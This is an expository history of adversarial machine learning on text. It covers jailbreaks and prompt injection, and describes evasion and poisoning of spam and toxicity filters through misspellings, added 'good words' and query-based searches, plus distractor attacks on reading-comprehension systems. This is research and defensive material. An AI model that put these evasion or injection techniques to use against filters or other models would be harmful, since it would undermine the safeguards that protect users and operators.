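# Adversarial attacks on language models between natural language processing and computer security

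## What adversarial machine learning is and who works on it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on learned systems and of defences against them. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter, for instance, might be fitted to millions of old emails, and a chatbot to a large part of the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. By this definition, finding a sentence that makes a chatbot misbehave is an adversarial attack, while stealing the password to its server is an ordinary computer crime.

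Attacks on systems that handle text fall between natural language processing (NLP) and computer security. NLP researchers build programs that work with human language, and security researchers study how people break systems and how to stop them. The two groups have often looked at the same failure and drawn different conclusions.

### Classifiers, language models and gradients

A text classifier takes a piece of text and returns a label or a score, such as the probability that an email is spam. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text, and most large ones write by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is the unit of text the model processes, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A common word is often a single token but splits into several when misspelled, so a change that a reader barely notices can give the model a quite different input.

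Training a language model only to predict text does not make it a good assistant. Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* that web text contains plenty of abuse and few instructions paired with good answers. Developers therefore train the model further on sample instructions with suitable responses and on human judgements of which responses are better. This is called alignment training because it aims to make the model's behaviour match what its developers intend, and it is the reason a chatbot refuses some requests.

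Classifiers and language models both learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The gradient gives, for each number that goes into the calculation, the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that number changes a little. Training follows the gradient downhill by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and climb instead, by adjusting the input. For an image, the simplest version is a single step:

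$$x^* = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those pixels, and $\epsilon$ is the most any pixel may change. Every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

Text is harder to alter this way, because a letter can't be changed by a small amount. Attackers use the gradient to rank possible substitutions and then try the most promising ones. Al Mamun and Abu-Ghazaleh's tutorial slides, *Thinking like a Hacker*, show one such method, HotFlip, applied to a news classifier. The classifier first labeled a sentence about British politics "World" with 75% confidence. After HotFlip changed "opposition" to "oBposition", the classifier labeled the sentence "Business" with 94% confidence.

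### Threat models and kinds of attack

Whether anyone should worry about that capital B depends on who could have put it there and why. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of security is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model.

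An attacker may want to cause any error or a specific one. For example, a malware author wants a scanner to classify a malicious program as harmless, and has no use for a scanner that flags harmless programs as malicious.

A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its answers. Many real situations lie in between. For example, an attacker may know a model's design but not its parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs' principle. Designers may still keep a secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

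Capability covers what the attacker can alter, such as the training data, the input, the documents a model will read, and sometimes the parameters. When the attacker alters an input, researchers usually limit the perturbation, which is the change from the ordinary input $x$ to the altered input $x'$. They choose a measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$ and require $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$. The limit reflects the idea that a small change should leave the right answer unchanged. It suits images fairly well but malware hardly at all, because malware authors can change as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage.

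An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use to make the model err, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning tampers with training data to change how a model later behaves. Vassilev and colleagues give the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted within a day of its release in 2016. Training-data extraction recovers text from a model's training data by querying the model. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in text that a model reads, making it act against the wishes of its user or developer, as when a seller hides a message in a product page for a customer's automated shopping assistant to read. Usage is not settled. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), for example, applies "prompt injection" to what most writers would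 call jailbreaks.

Security researchers sort the resulting harms into three categories that long predate machine learning. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can get at information. A person who extracts a stranger's address from a chatbot breaches confidentiality, though Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers in this field tend to say "privacy". Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the information or the workings of the system, and slipping a malicious program past a scanner violates it. Availability means that users can use the system when they need it. An attacker who writes product reviews that take a scoring model unusually long to process is attacking availability.

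Jailbreaks fit this scheme badly. A user who gets a chatbot to give instructions for a bomb has not necessarily read private data or interrupted a service, and the system has done what the user asked. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add a separate category for generative systems, misuse enablement, which covers attacks that get around the owner's restrictions on a system's use.

Research is spread very unevenly across these headings. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment method built on attack papers published since 2010, classed over 80% of its recorded attacks, and 94% of those in NLP, as attacks on integrity. Attacks on availability made up 4% overall. These shares are approximate because a language model extracted the records, and a manual check of 50 of them gave an average accuracy of 0.8.

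### Four communities and one comment filter

For most of its history, the field mainly studied images. Computer vision accounted for 56% of the papers in *FRAME* and cybersecurity for 21%. During the rise in vision research that peaked in 2021, vision papers outnumbered NLP papers ten to one. Researchers who turned to language therefore inherited habits from other fields, and the four communities now involved each have their own idea of what counts as a result. A small early attack on a comment filter shows how much these ideas differ.

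The filter was Perspective, a service from Google and its offshoot Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. (Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.) Its developers had collected millions of comments from publishers, asked panels of ten people to rate them, and trained a model on the ratings. A public demonstration page let anyone type a phrase and see its score.

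Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive phrases from that page and misspelt the insults. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered the toxicity score of a sentence about climate change from 84% to 20%, and putting a dot inside "stupid" lowered another sentence's score from 86% to 2%. Across the nine phrases, scores of 79% to 91% fell to between 2% and 20%, though any reader would still have understood the insults.

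NLP researchers want findings about language ability, so for them the most telling part of the paper is a test that a troll would have no reason to run. Hosseini and colleagues also negated the phrases. "You're not an idiot" still scored 73%, and the nine negated versions ranged from 65% to 84%. The filter was evidently responding far more to the presence of certain words than to the meaning of the sentence. Later NLP work followed the same line. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a benchmark of toxic language that earlier tests had tended to miss, ran Perspective on it, and reported serious shortcomings in several categories. Such a benchmark shows which kinds of language a model handles badly, without involving an attacker.

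Security researchers ask who would do this and what they would gain. They care much more about the misspelling than the negation, because the attacker is a commenter who wants abuse to appear under an article. He cannot see the model, but he can query it. Perspective was built to return scores quickly enough for a website to show them to commenters as they typed, which would give an attacker free feedback on every attempt. A misspelling that worked in one phrase also tended to work in others, so he could compile a dictionary of misspellings once and reuse it. Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that an attacker might be able to poison the training data, since the page invited users to correct its scores and the developers might train on the corrections.

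A security reviewer would still object that the experiment ran on a demonstration page and not on a working comment section. *The New York Times* planned to have the filter flag comments for human moderators, so how much a low score would have helped an attacker there depends on whether anyone read the unflagged comments. A spell-checker in front of the filter would undo many of the tricks but could raise more false alarms. Blocking people after repeated failures would slow the search for a spelling that works.

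By this standard, the attack's crudeness counts in its favour, because people who want to get past a filter do something simple, like adding a dot. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever used gradients to escape detection.

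Machine-learning researchers want a measured worst case. Suppose the rules allow one dot inside each insult. "Stupid" has five gaps between its letters, so there are five versions to try. A filter that catches four of them scores 80% on average and zero in the worst case, because the attacker will pick the fifth. Carlini and colleagues define the general quantity as an average of worst cases, which for a test set of $n$ inputs comes to

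$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\mathcal{D}(x_i,\,z)\,\leq\,\epsilon} \mathrm{loss}(y_i, f(z))$$

The average worst-case loss of a model $f$ is the mean, over all inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, of the highest loss that any permitted alteration $z$ can cause. The maximum is easy to find for one word and one dot, but a comment with ten such words already has nearly ten million versions, and for most problems nobody can compute the true maximum. Researchers instead run the strongest attack they can devise and report its result. If the attack is weak, the defence looks better than it is, which is why there is demand for adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

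Hosseini and colleagues tested nine phrases and deliberately varied the type of error instead of searching for the most damaging one, so they showed that the failure exists but did not measure how common it is. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the usual standard for measuring robustness, under which a network is robust if it correctly classifies a certain share of altered test items, but finds it unclear how this carries over to real deployments.

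Alignment researchers look for a model that does what its developers trained it not to do. A comment filter doesn't fit that description well because it has nothing to refuse. At most, they could say that its developers wanted it to recognise abuse, and that training on the panels' ratings taught it something that usually gives the same results as recognising abuse, but not when someone adds a dot. If developers trained a chatbot never to write insults and a user got one out of it by misspelling the request, alignment researchers would count that as a result, even if nobody gained by it and however much the user had changed the request. Shayegani and colleagues make much the same distinction between attacks on classifiers, which induce errors, and jailbreaks, which bring out unsafe outputs. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* treats successful attacks of this sort as a threat to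 the whole attempt to give language models the right values.

Attacks that aim for harmful output have a vaguer measure of success than attacks on a filter. A filter's score either drops or it does not, but "harmful" output has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Researchers commonly use another language model as a judge, and many such judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes that researchers who want to improve attack algorithms set aside the broad question of alignment and work on narrow targets, such as explicit instructions to use slurs, a problem quite close to that of the comment filter.

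Much of this work is now called trustworthy machine learning, a term for research on security, privacy, robustness, fairness, transparency and related properties of learned systems. Shayegani and colleagues describe attacks on language models as a subfield of it that combines the perspectives of NLP and security. NIST publishes its taxonomy in a series on "Trustworthy and Responsible AI".

### Three motives for studying attacks

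The communities have different standards partly because they have different reasons for doing the work. Carlini and colleagues list three common motives for testing defences against adversarial examples.

One motive is to protect a system from attackers such as spammers, malware authors, or advertisers who want to get past an ad-blocker. This motive needs a plausible attacker, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some popular examples lack one. Real adversaries may have little financial reason to alter road signs to confuse self-driving cars, for instance, though researchers often cite this attack.

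Another reason to study attacks is to learn how a system behaves at its worst, whether or not anyone is trying to attack it. Random testing is poor at this. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly. If a powerful adversary searches hard and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the system won't fail by chance either.

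The remaining motive is to measure how close machine learning is to human abilities. Models match or beat people on many standard tests, yet an adversary can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing with changes that would not trouble an uninformed human. Of the three motives, this is the closest to the NLP researcher's interest in Perspective, since a person can easily read "idiiot".

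Alignment is missing from the list, which is unsurprising because chatbots that refused requests were not yet in wide public use in 2019. The omission is more surprising in Shayegani and colleagues' 2023 survey, much of which is about jailbreaks. They give only two main reasons for studying attacks, to understand the security and robustness of models and to improve the models, and neither refers to what developers trained a model to refuse.

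Researchers' reasons for studying attacks should determine their methods. Carlini and colleagues contrast stopping a real spammer from fooling a particular filter with measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision system. Researchers studying the spammer can reasonably limit what the attacker knows, because the spammer has no direct access to the model. Those testing the car have no particular attacker in mind, and any limit they set on the search may hide the failure they were trying to find.

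## Spam filters: the first attacks on text classifiers, 2004 to 2013

Spam filters were among the first machine-learning systems that people attacked for money. Spammers earned nothing from blocked messages, so they had reason to study the filters and change their messages. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued that spammers could get around any other barrier but still had to deliver their sales pitch, so software that recognised the pitch would beat them. His filter, which combined the spam probabilities of individual words, missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000.

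John Graham-Cumming reported in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers seemed to have noticed POPFile, his free program for sorting email, and had started to respond. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) says there were only two ways past such a filter, which were to add innocent words or use fewer incriminating ones. Misspelling, which worked so well on Perspective, backfired. Graham's filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because it kept learning from his mail and hardly anyone but spammers wrote the second. The gap was wider than it would have been for most people, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam. Rewriting the pitch in blander language was more promising, but each spammer would have had to do it by hand. Graham remarked that automating the job would take AI, which can now do it.

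Researchers were slower to consider how spammers would respond to filters. Tom Fawcett of Hewlett-Packard complained in 2004 that they generally treated spam filtering as a static text classification task, as if the mail would stay the same once the filter was in use.

### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

The most popular statistical filters used a method called naive Bayes, which scores each word separately and adds up the scores. If $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are the words in a message $X$, the total is

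$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term compares how often one word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The filter estimates these frequencies by counting words in mail that people have labelled.

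Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the first term is zero, and the filter blocks any message scoring above 0. A message contains two spam words, one scoring +2 and the other +3. (With natural logarithms, +2 means the word is about 7.4 times as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate mail.) The total is +5, so the filter blocks the message. The spammer then adds harmless words that score −1.2 each. Four of them bring the total to 5 − 4.8 = +0.2, which is still too high. A fifth brings it to 5 − 6 = −1.0, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

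The method is "naive" because it assumes that, within spam or within legitimate mail, words occur independently of one another. The five harmless words therefore count in full even if they are unrelated to each other and to the product on sale.

### Graham-Cumming's two attacks

Spammers can't see the scores, though, and Graham thought they couldn't guess them either. The words that most strongly suggest a message is legitimate are the names of the recipient's friends and the terms used in their job, which differ for every recipient. Graham-Cumming tested this with two attacks on POPFile and presented them at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004.

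Graham-Cumming (2006) recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that in the first attack he added random words to a short spam message. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

For the second, Graham-Cumming arranged to get feedback. Each message carried a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server, which lets the sender know that the message arrived. He used the results to train a second Bayesian filter to identify words that would defeat the first. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

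This attack worked, but it was too inefficient for spammers to profit from. Sending 10,000 test messages to each of a million addresses would take ten billion messages, and the words that worked on one person's filter might not work on another's. A user could also stop the attack by turning off remote images.

Filter vendors disagreed about whether added words were a real threat, and Graham-Cumming noticed that their opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, said that adding words beat Bayesian filters, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that it had little effect.

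### Classification as a game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains from every correct decision and loses from every mistake, far more from blocking a legitimate message than from letting spam through. The adversary gains when a spam message gets through but loses something with each change he makes to it.

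His best move is to find the cheapest disguise. Let $W_i$ be the cost of changing feature $i$ of the message, $\Delta_i$ the amount by which that change lowers the score, and $\text{gap}(x)$ the distance of the original message above the blocking threshold. He chooses a set of changes $S$ that solves

$$\min_{S} \sum_{i \in S} W_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i \geq \text{gap}(x)$$

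In the example above, the gap is 5 and each harmless word lowers the score by 1.2, so the spammer needs at least five words to close it. If each word costs 1, he will add them only if getting the message through is worth more than 5. He also won't change the message so much that it stops selling the product. His business interests limit the perturbation, regardless of whether anyone would notice the change.

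The classifier then replies. When a message $x'$ arrives, it asks how likely a spammer would be to send exactly this, given that he disguises his mail. Writing $A(x)$ for the disguised form of an original message $x$, the answer is

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x\,:\,A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

The sum runs over every original spam that the adversary would have turned into $x'$, including $x'$ itself if the adversary would have left it unchanged. A message with two spam words and just enough harmless ones to fall below the threshold now looks suspicious, because a spammer starting from the two spam words would have produced that same message.

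Dalvi and colleagues tested ordinary naive Bayes and their adversary-aware version on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate message set at 10 times that for missing a spam, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. Once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, ordinary naive Bayes missed all 481, while the adversary-aware version missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, an idea that NLP researchers took up again many years later, ordinary naive Bayes missed 408 and the adversary-aware version missed 164.

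The recovery from 481 to 93 is impressive but somewhat circular, since the simulated spammer followed exactly the strategy the defence expected. The method also assumes that each side knows the other's costs. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for many rounds in the word-adding scenario, it never settled. Harmless words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, so he stopped using them until they became harmless again.

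### Good word attacks on a shared filter

Real spammers don't have a copy of the filter's scores. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the filter perfectly, and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending queries. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, they measured how much effort this would take on real email.

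They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression. Both methods add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy sets the weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both filters were global, meaning they were trained on all users' mail together. A shared filter makes an attack much more worthwhile for a spammer, because a list of words that beats it works on every inbox it protects.

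Lowd and Meek set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

Passive attackers, who get no feedback, had three options. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so many spammers already used them that they had become a sign of spam. Adding common English words worked, but usually took more than 1,000 of them. The best option by far was to add words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam, which anyone could find by comparing public collections of text. Using Reuters news articles as the sample of ordinary English, attackers needed only 112 words to beat naive Bayes.

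Active attackers could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. They began with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changed the legitimate one a word at a time until the filter blocked it, which gave them a message just barely classified as spam. They then added dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that got the message through the filter was a good word. A longer version of the procedure ranked the good words to find the strongest.

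| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes (queries) | Words needed against maximum entropy (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under normal conditions, but it was easier to beat for an attacker who could test it. It gained its accuracy partly by giving some words very large weights. Adding the one word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate email supplied 63% of the change in score that a typical blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

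Whether 60,000 queries is a lot depends on how much spam they help deliver. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million spams past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was to retrain the filter often. Before retraining, the first kind of active attack cut the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63%, and it got nearly all spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the same list of words. Lowd and Meek said they could only assume "(and hope!)" that filters would retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

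### Barreno's map of possible attacks

By 2006 there were enough attacks to classify. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, who came from computer security, used network intrusion detection software as their running example in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). They classified attacks along three dimensions.

- **Influence.** Causative attacks change the training data, and exploratory attacks leave it alone. Most researchers now say poisoning and evasion.
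- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a small set, while an indiscriminate attacker is happy with any error of the right kind. The authors treat this as a continuous scale.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something bad accepted as good. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes useless.

Adding good words to a spam message is an exploratory integrity attack. Graham-Cumming, like many people who worked on filters at the time, calls it "Bayesian poisoning", although it doesn't tamper with training data. His 2006 article also describes attacks that do. In one, he flooded a filter that was learning from its own decisions with spam messages that each contained one made-up word, which diluted the evidence against every real spam word. This causative integrity attack was impractical because it took 341,700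 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spams delivered.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd tried a causative availability attack in 2004. They put common English words into spam so that the filter would learn to distrust those words. In one of their tests, by Graham-Cumming's account, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%. Blocking legitimate mail can help a spammer only indirectly, by leading users who keep losing mail to switch the filter off.

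Barreno and colleagues also wanted to measure how hard an attacker must work. They took a very simple detector that accepts anything within a fixed distance $R$ of the average of its training data and then retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker can drag the average towards a forbidden point by repeatedly submitting data at the very edge of the accepted region. If the detector started with $N$ points and the attacker wants to move its centre by $D$ times $R$, he needs at least

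$$M \geq N\left(e^{D} - 1\right)$$

points. With 1,000 points to begin with, moving the centre by two radii takes at least 6,389 malicious points, and three radii takes 19,086. Nobody would use so crude a detector, and the calculation assumes that all the new data comes from the attacker. But it expresses security as a price, as Lowd and Meek had done with their queries.

The third line does not include privacy, although the paper mentions that a classifier might reveal confidential information about its training data. Later versions of the scheme added privacy, and NIST's current taxonomy also sorts attacks by what they violate.

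### The turn to images in 2013

Up to this point, most attacks were on linear classifiers, which add up weights. Many researchers hoped that more complicated, nonlinear classifiers would hold up better, and early evidence seemed to support this. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, cites a 2013 study in which Šrndić and Laskov attacked a detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear version succeeded on only 0.025% of the files.

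Battista Biggio, also the first author of the history, suspected that the attack was the wrong one, since it suited linear classifiers. In 2013 he and his colleagues instead followed the gradient of the classifier's score, which defeated both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. They also showed that an attacker without access to the target could train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and expect the result to work on the target. They tested the attack on malicious files and on images of handwritten digits, where its changes are easy to see.

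Szegedy and colleagues arrived at gradient attacks in the same year while trying to understand what deep networks for recognising objects had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change the network's answer. These changes were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli the researchers had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change.

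The two groups were solving different problems. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the nearest input $x'$ that the classifier $f$ labels differently:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

Biggio and colleagues fixed a budget for changes and looked for the most convincing error within it. If $g(x')$ is the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer, they solved

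$$\max_{x'} \; g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq d_{\max}$$

The first problem is useful for measuring how sensitive a network is. The second is closer to what a criminal would want, because a message that barely gets past the filter today may fail after the next update. Biggio and Roli think the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. They prefer to plot how a classifier's accuracy falls as the attacker's budget grows.

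Researchers turned their attention to changes that people cannot see. By late 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures from the previous two years alone. The puzzle was real even without an attacker, since a network that changes its answer for no reason a person can see has evidently not learned to see as people do.

When researchers stopped assuming that an attacker had to make a profit, they lost the limits this had placed on attacks. A spammer's altered message still had to sell something, and his earnings had to cover the cost of his queries. An image researcher could pick a distance measure and a limit $\epsilon$, and nothing outside the experiment would show whether the choice was sensible. Retraining had been the best defence against spammers because it made their old word lists worthless, but it counts for little in a test that measures only whether some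 small change can fool the network.

Spammers had been altering images for years, and they made no effort to hide it. When filters began to read text, some spammers put their text into images, and when filters began to read images, these spammers covered them with random noise. Biggio and Roli date the first of these tricks to 2005, though Graham had already seen it in 2003. The noise was visible and looked much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, but this didn't matter to spammers as long as people could still read the advertisement.

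The earlier work was not entirely realistic. Dalvi and colleagues invented their spammer's budget, and none of these papers measured what a real spammer earned. Security researchers were also moving towards worst-case analysis before images became the main focus. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) assumes that the attacker knows all the training data, acknowledges that this is generally unrealistic, and defends it as a worst-case analysis. Security researchers worked on images too. One demonstration in *Wild Patterns* makes a humanoid robot mistake a bottle of laundry detergent for a cup, an attack with no obvious financial motive.

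### The argument over when the field began

Biggio and Roli trace adversarial machine learning to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, followed by Lowd and Meek. They also point to a 2007 workshop and an annual meeting on AI and security that was in its tenth year by 2017. Many papers on deep networks treat a 2014 conference paper by Szegedy and colleagues as the start of the field, which Biggio and Roli call its primary misconception. Huang, Joseph and colleagues were already using the field's present name in a paper expanded from a 2010 talk, where they defined adversarial machine learning and described it as emerging.

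There are earlier candidates. Barreno and colleagues trace the theory to Kearns and Li, who showed in 1988 that a learner can generally keep its error rate below $\epsilon$ only if an adversary controls less than $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the training data. For an error rate of 10%, that is about one example in eleven. Biggio and Roli themselves mention that Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingerprints before the 2004 work on spam filters. Spammers were also attacking filters before researchers described the attacks, if undocumented attacks count.

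Biggio has an obvious interest in an early date, since it gives his own group more of the credit. But he and Roli also make a practical complaint, arguing that newcomers spent years rediscovering what others had already published. Distillation, a well-known defence for deep networks, was defeated by an attack through a substitute model, a method Biggio's group had described in 2013. Training a network on adversarial examples is also similar to what Dalvi and colleagues did in 2004, when they adapted a filter to simulated attacks.

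There is a strong case for dating attacks on text classifiers to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek studied attacks on a text classifier, specified the adversary's goals and limits, and measured how often the attacks succeeded. The 2013 date fits research into why a network that performs so well can fail when its input is changed in a way nobody can see. Biggio and Roli concede that the two lines of work started from different premises.

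## Tests that try to break language systems: from reading comprehension to red teaming

Researchers who attacked image classifiers could make changes too small to see. Text has no real equivalent, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) used this difficulty to build a test. They wrote sentences that looked relevant to a question but didn't answer it, added them to the passage, and checked whether a system could tell the difference. They did this because they doubted that systems scoring well on a standard reading test understood what they read, not because they were worried about an attacker.

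### Distracting sentences in reading passages

The test was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. The usual score, F1, combines precision (how much of the system's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes). If the right answer is "John Elway" and a system gives "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so

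$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times 1}{\frac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

or 80%. The best system at the time averaged 84.7%, and people averaged 91.2%.

Jia and Liang gave a reading comprehension system called BiDAF a paragraph and asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF correctly answered Elway. When they added a sentence to the end of the paragraph about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

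Their main method, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps. One example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Software changes the question so that a statement answering it can't contradict the real answer. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
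2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list of 26 types, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, each correct the grammar. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

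AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the system and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. A simpler variant adds one of the sentences at random, so it needs no access to the system. Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions and had crowdworkers answer the same questions.

| | Original passage | One random distractor | Worst of up to five distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
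| Average of sixteen systems | 75.4% | 46.6% | 36.4% |
| People | 92.6% | 89.2% | 79.5% |

The last column is unfair to people because they make careless mistakes. Someone who slips on 5% of questions has about a 23% chance of slipping at least once in five tries, whether or not the added sentences are confusing. In the middle column, which is a better comparison, the systems lost 29 points and people about 3.

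A harsher attack used a program to search for ten words to add, whether or not they made sense. It lowered the average score of four systems from 75.7% to 6.7%.

Jia and Liang describe the reading systems as too stable, because they treated two sentences with different meanings alike if the sentences shared enough words. They contrast this with image classifiers, which are too sensitive and change their answers when nothing important has changed. In 96.6% of their failures on AddSent, the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence.

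Retraining helped less than it first seemed to. Training BiDAF on examples from the first three steps raised its score under AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, and the score dropped to 39.2%. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the specific fake answers it saw in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

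All sixteen systems are long obsolete, so their scores are now of historical interest. The retraining result is still a useful warning that a system can learn to pass a particular adversarial test without acquiring the ability the test was meant to measure.

### From a security contest to a linguistics contest

One way to avoid this is to have people keep inventing new examples. NLP researchers borrowed a format for this from computer security. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) describe a contest they created because existing security competitions mostly rewarded breaking software, not writing it well.

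Teams first had about two weeks to write a program to a given specification. One task was to write programs for a bank and its cash machine that could resist an attacker who intercepted the messages between them. Teams then searched each other's programs for flaws and submitted a test case to prove each one. Finally, the builders fixed their programs, and if one fix dealt with several reports, they lost points for only one flaw. They lost four times as many points for a security failure as for an ordinary bug. Breakers who found the same flaw split the points, which gave them a reason to look for obscure ones.

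The organisers could run this with very few staff because they had a correct reference program. A report of an ordinary bug counted only if the reference program passed the test and the program being tested failed it. In the largest of three contests in 2015, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and the software automatically rejected 15,314 of them. Across all three contests, which had 116 teams, teams that had also built a working program were better at finding security flaws in other teams' programs.

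*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted the contest for language. The idea came from a 2016 workshop where some panellists admitted that they could probably break any NLP system with very little effort. In the main task, builders supplied systems that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Breakers took a real sentence and changed it slightly to make what linguists call a minimal pair. A breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that a system would treat "mad" as negative.

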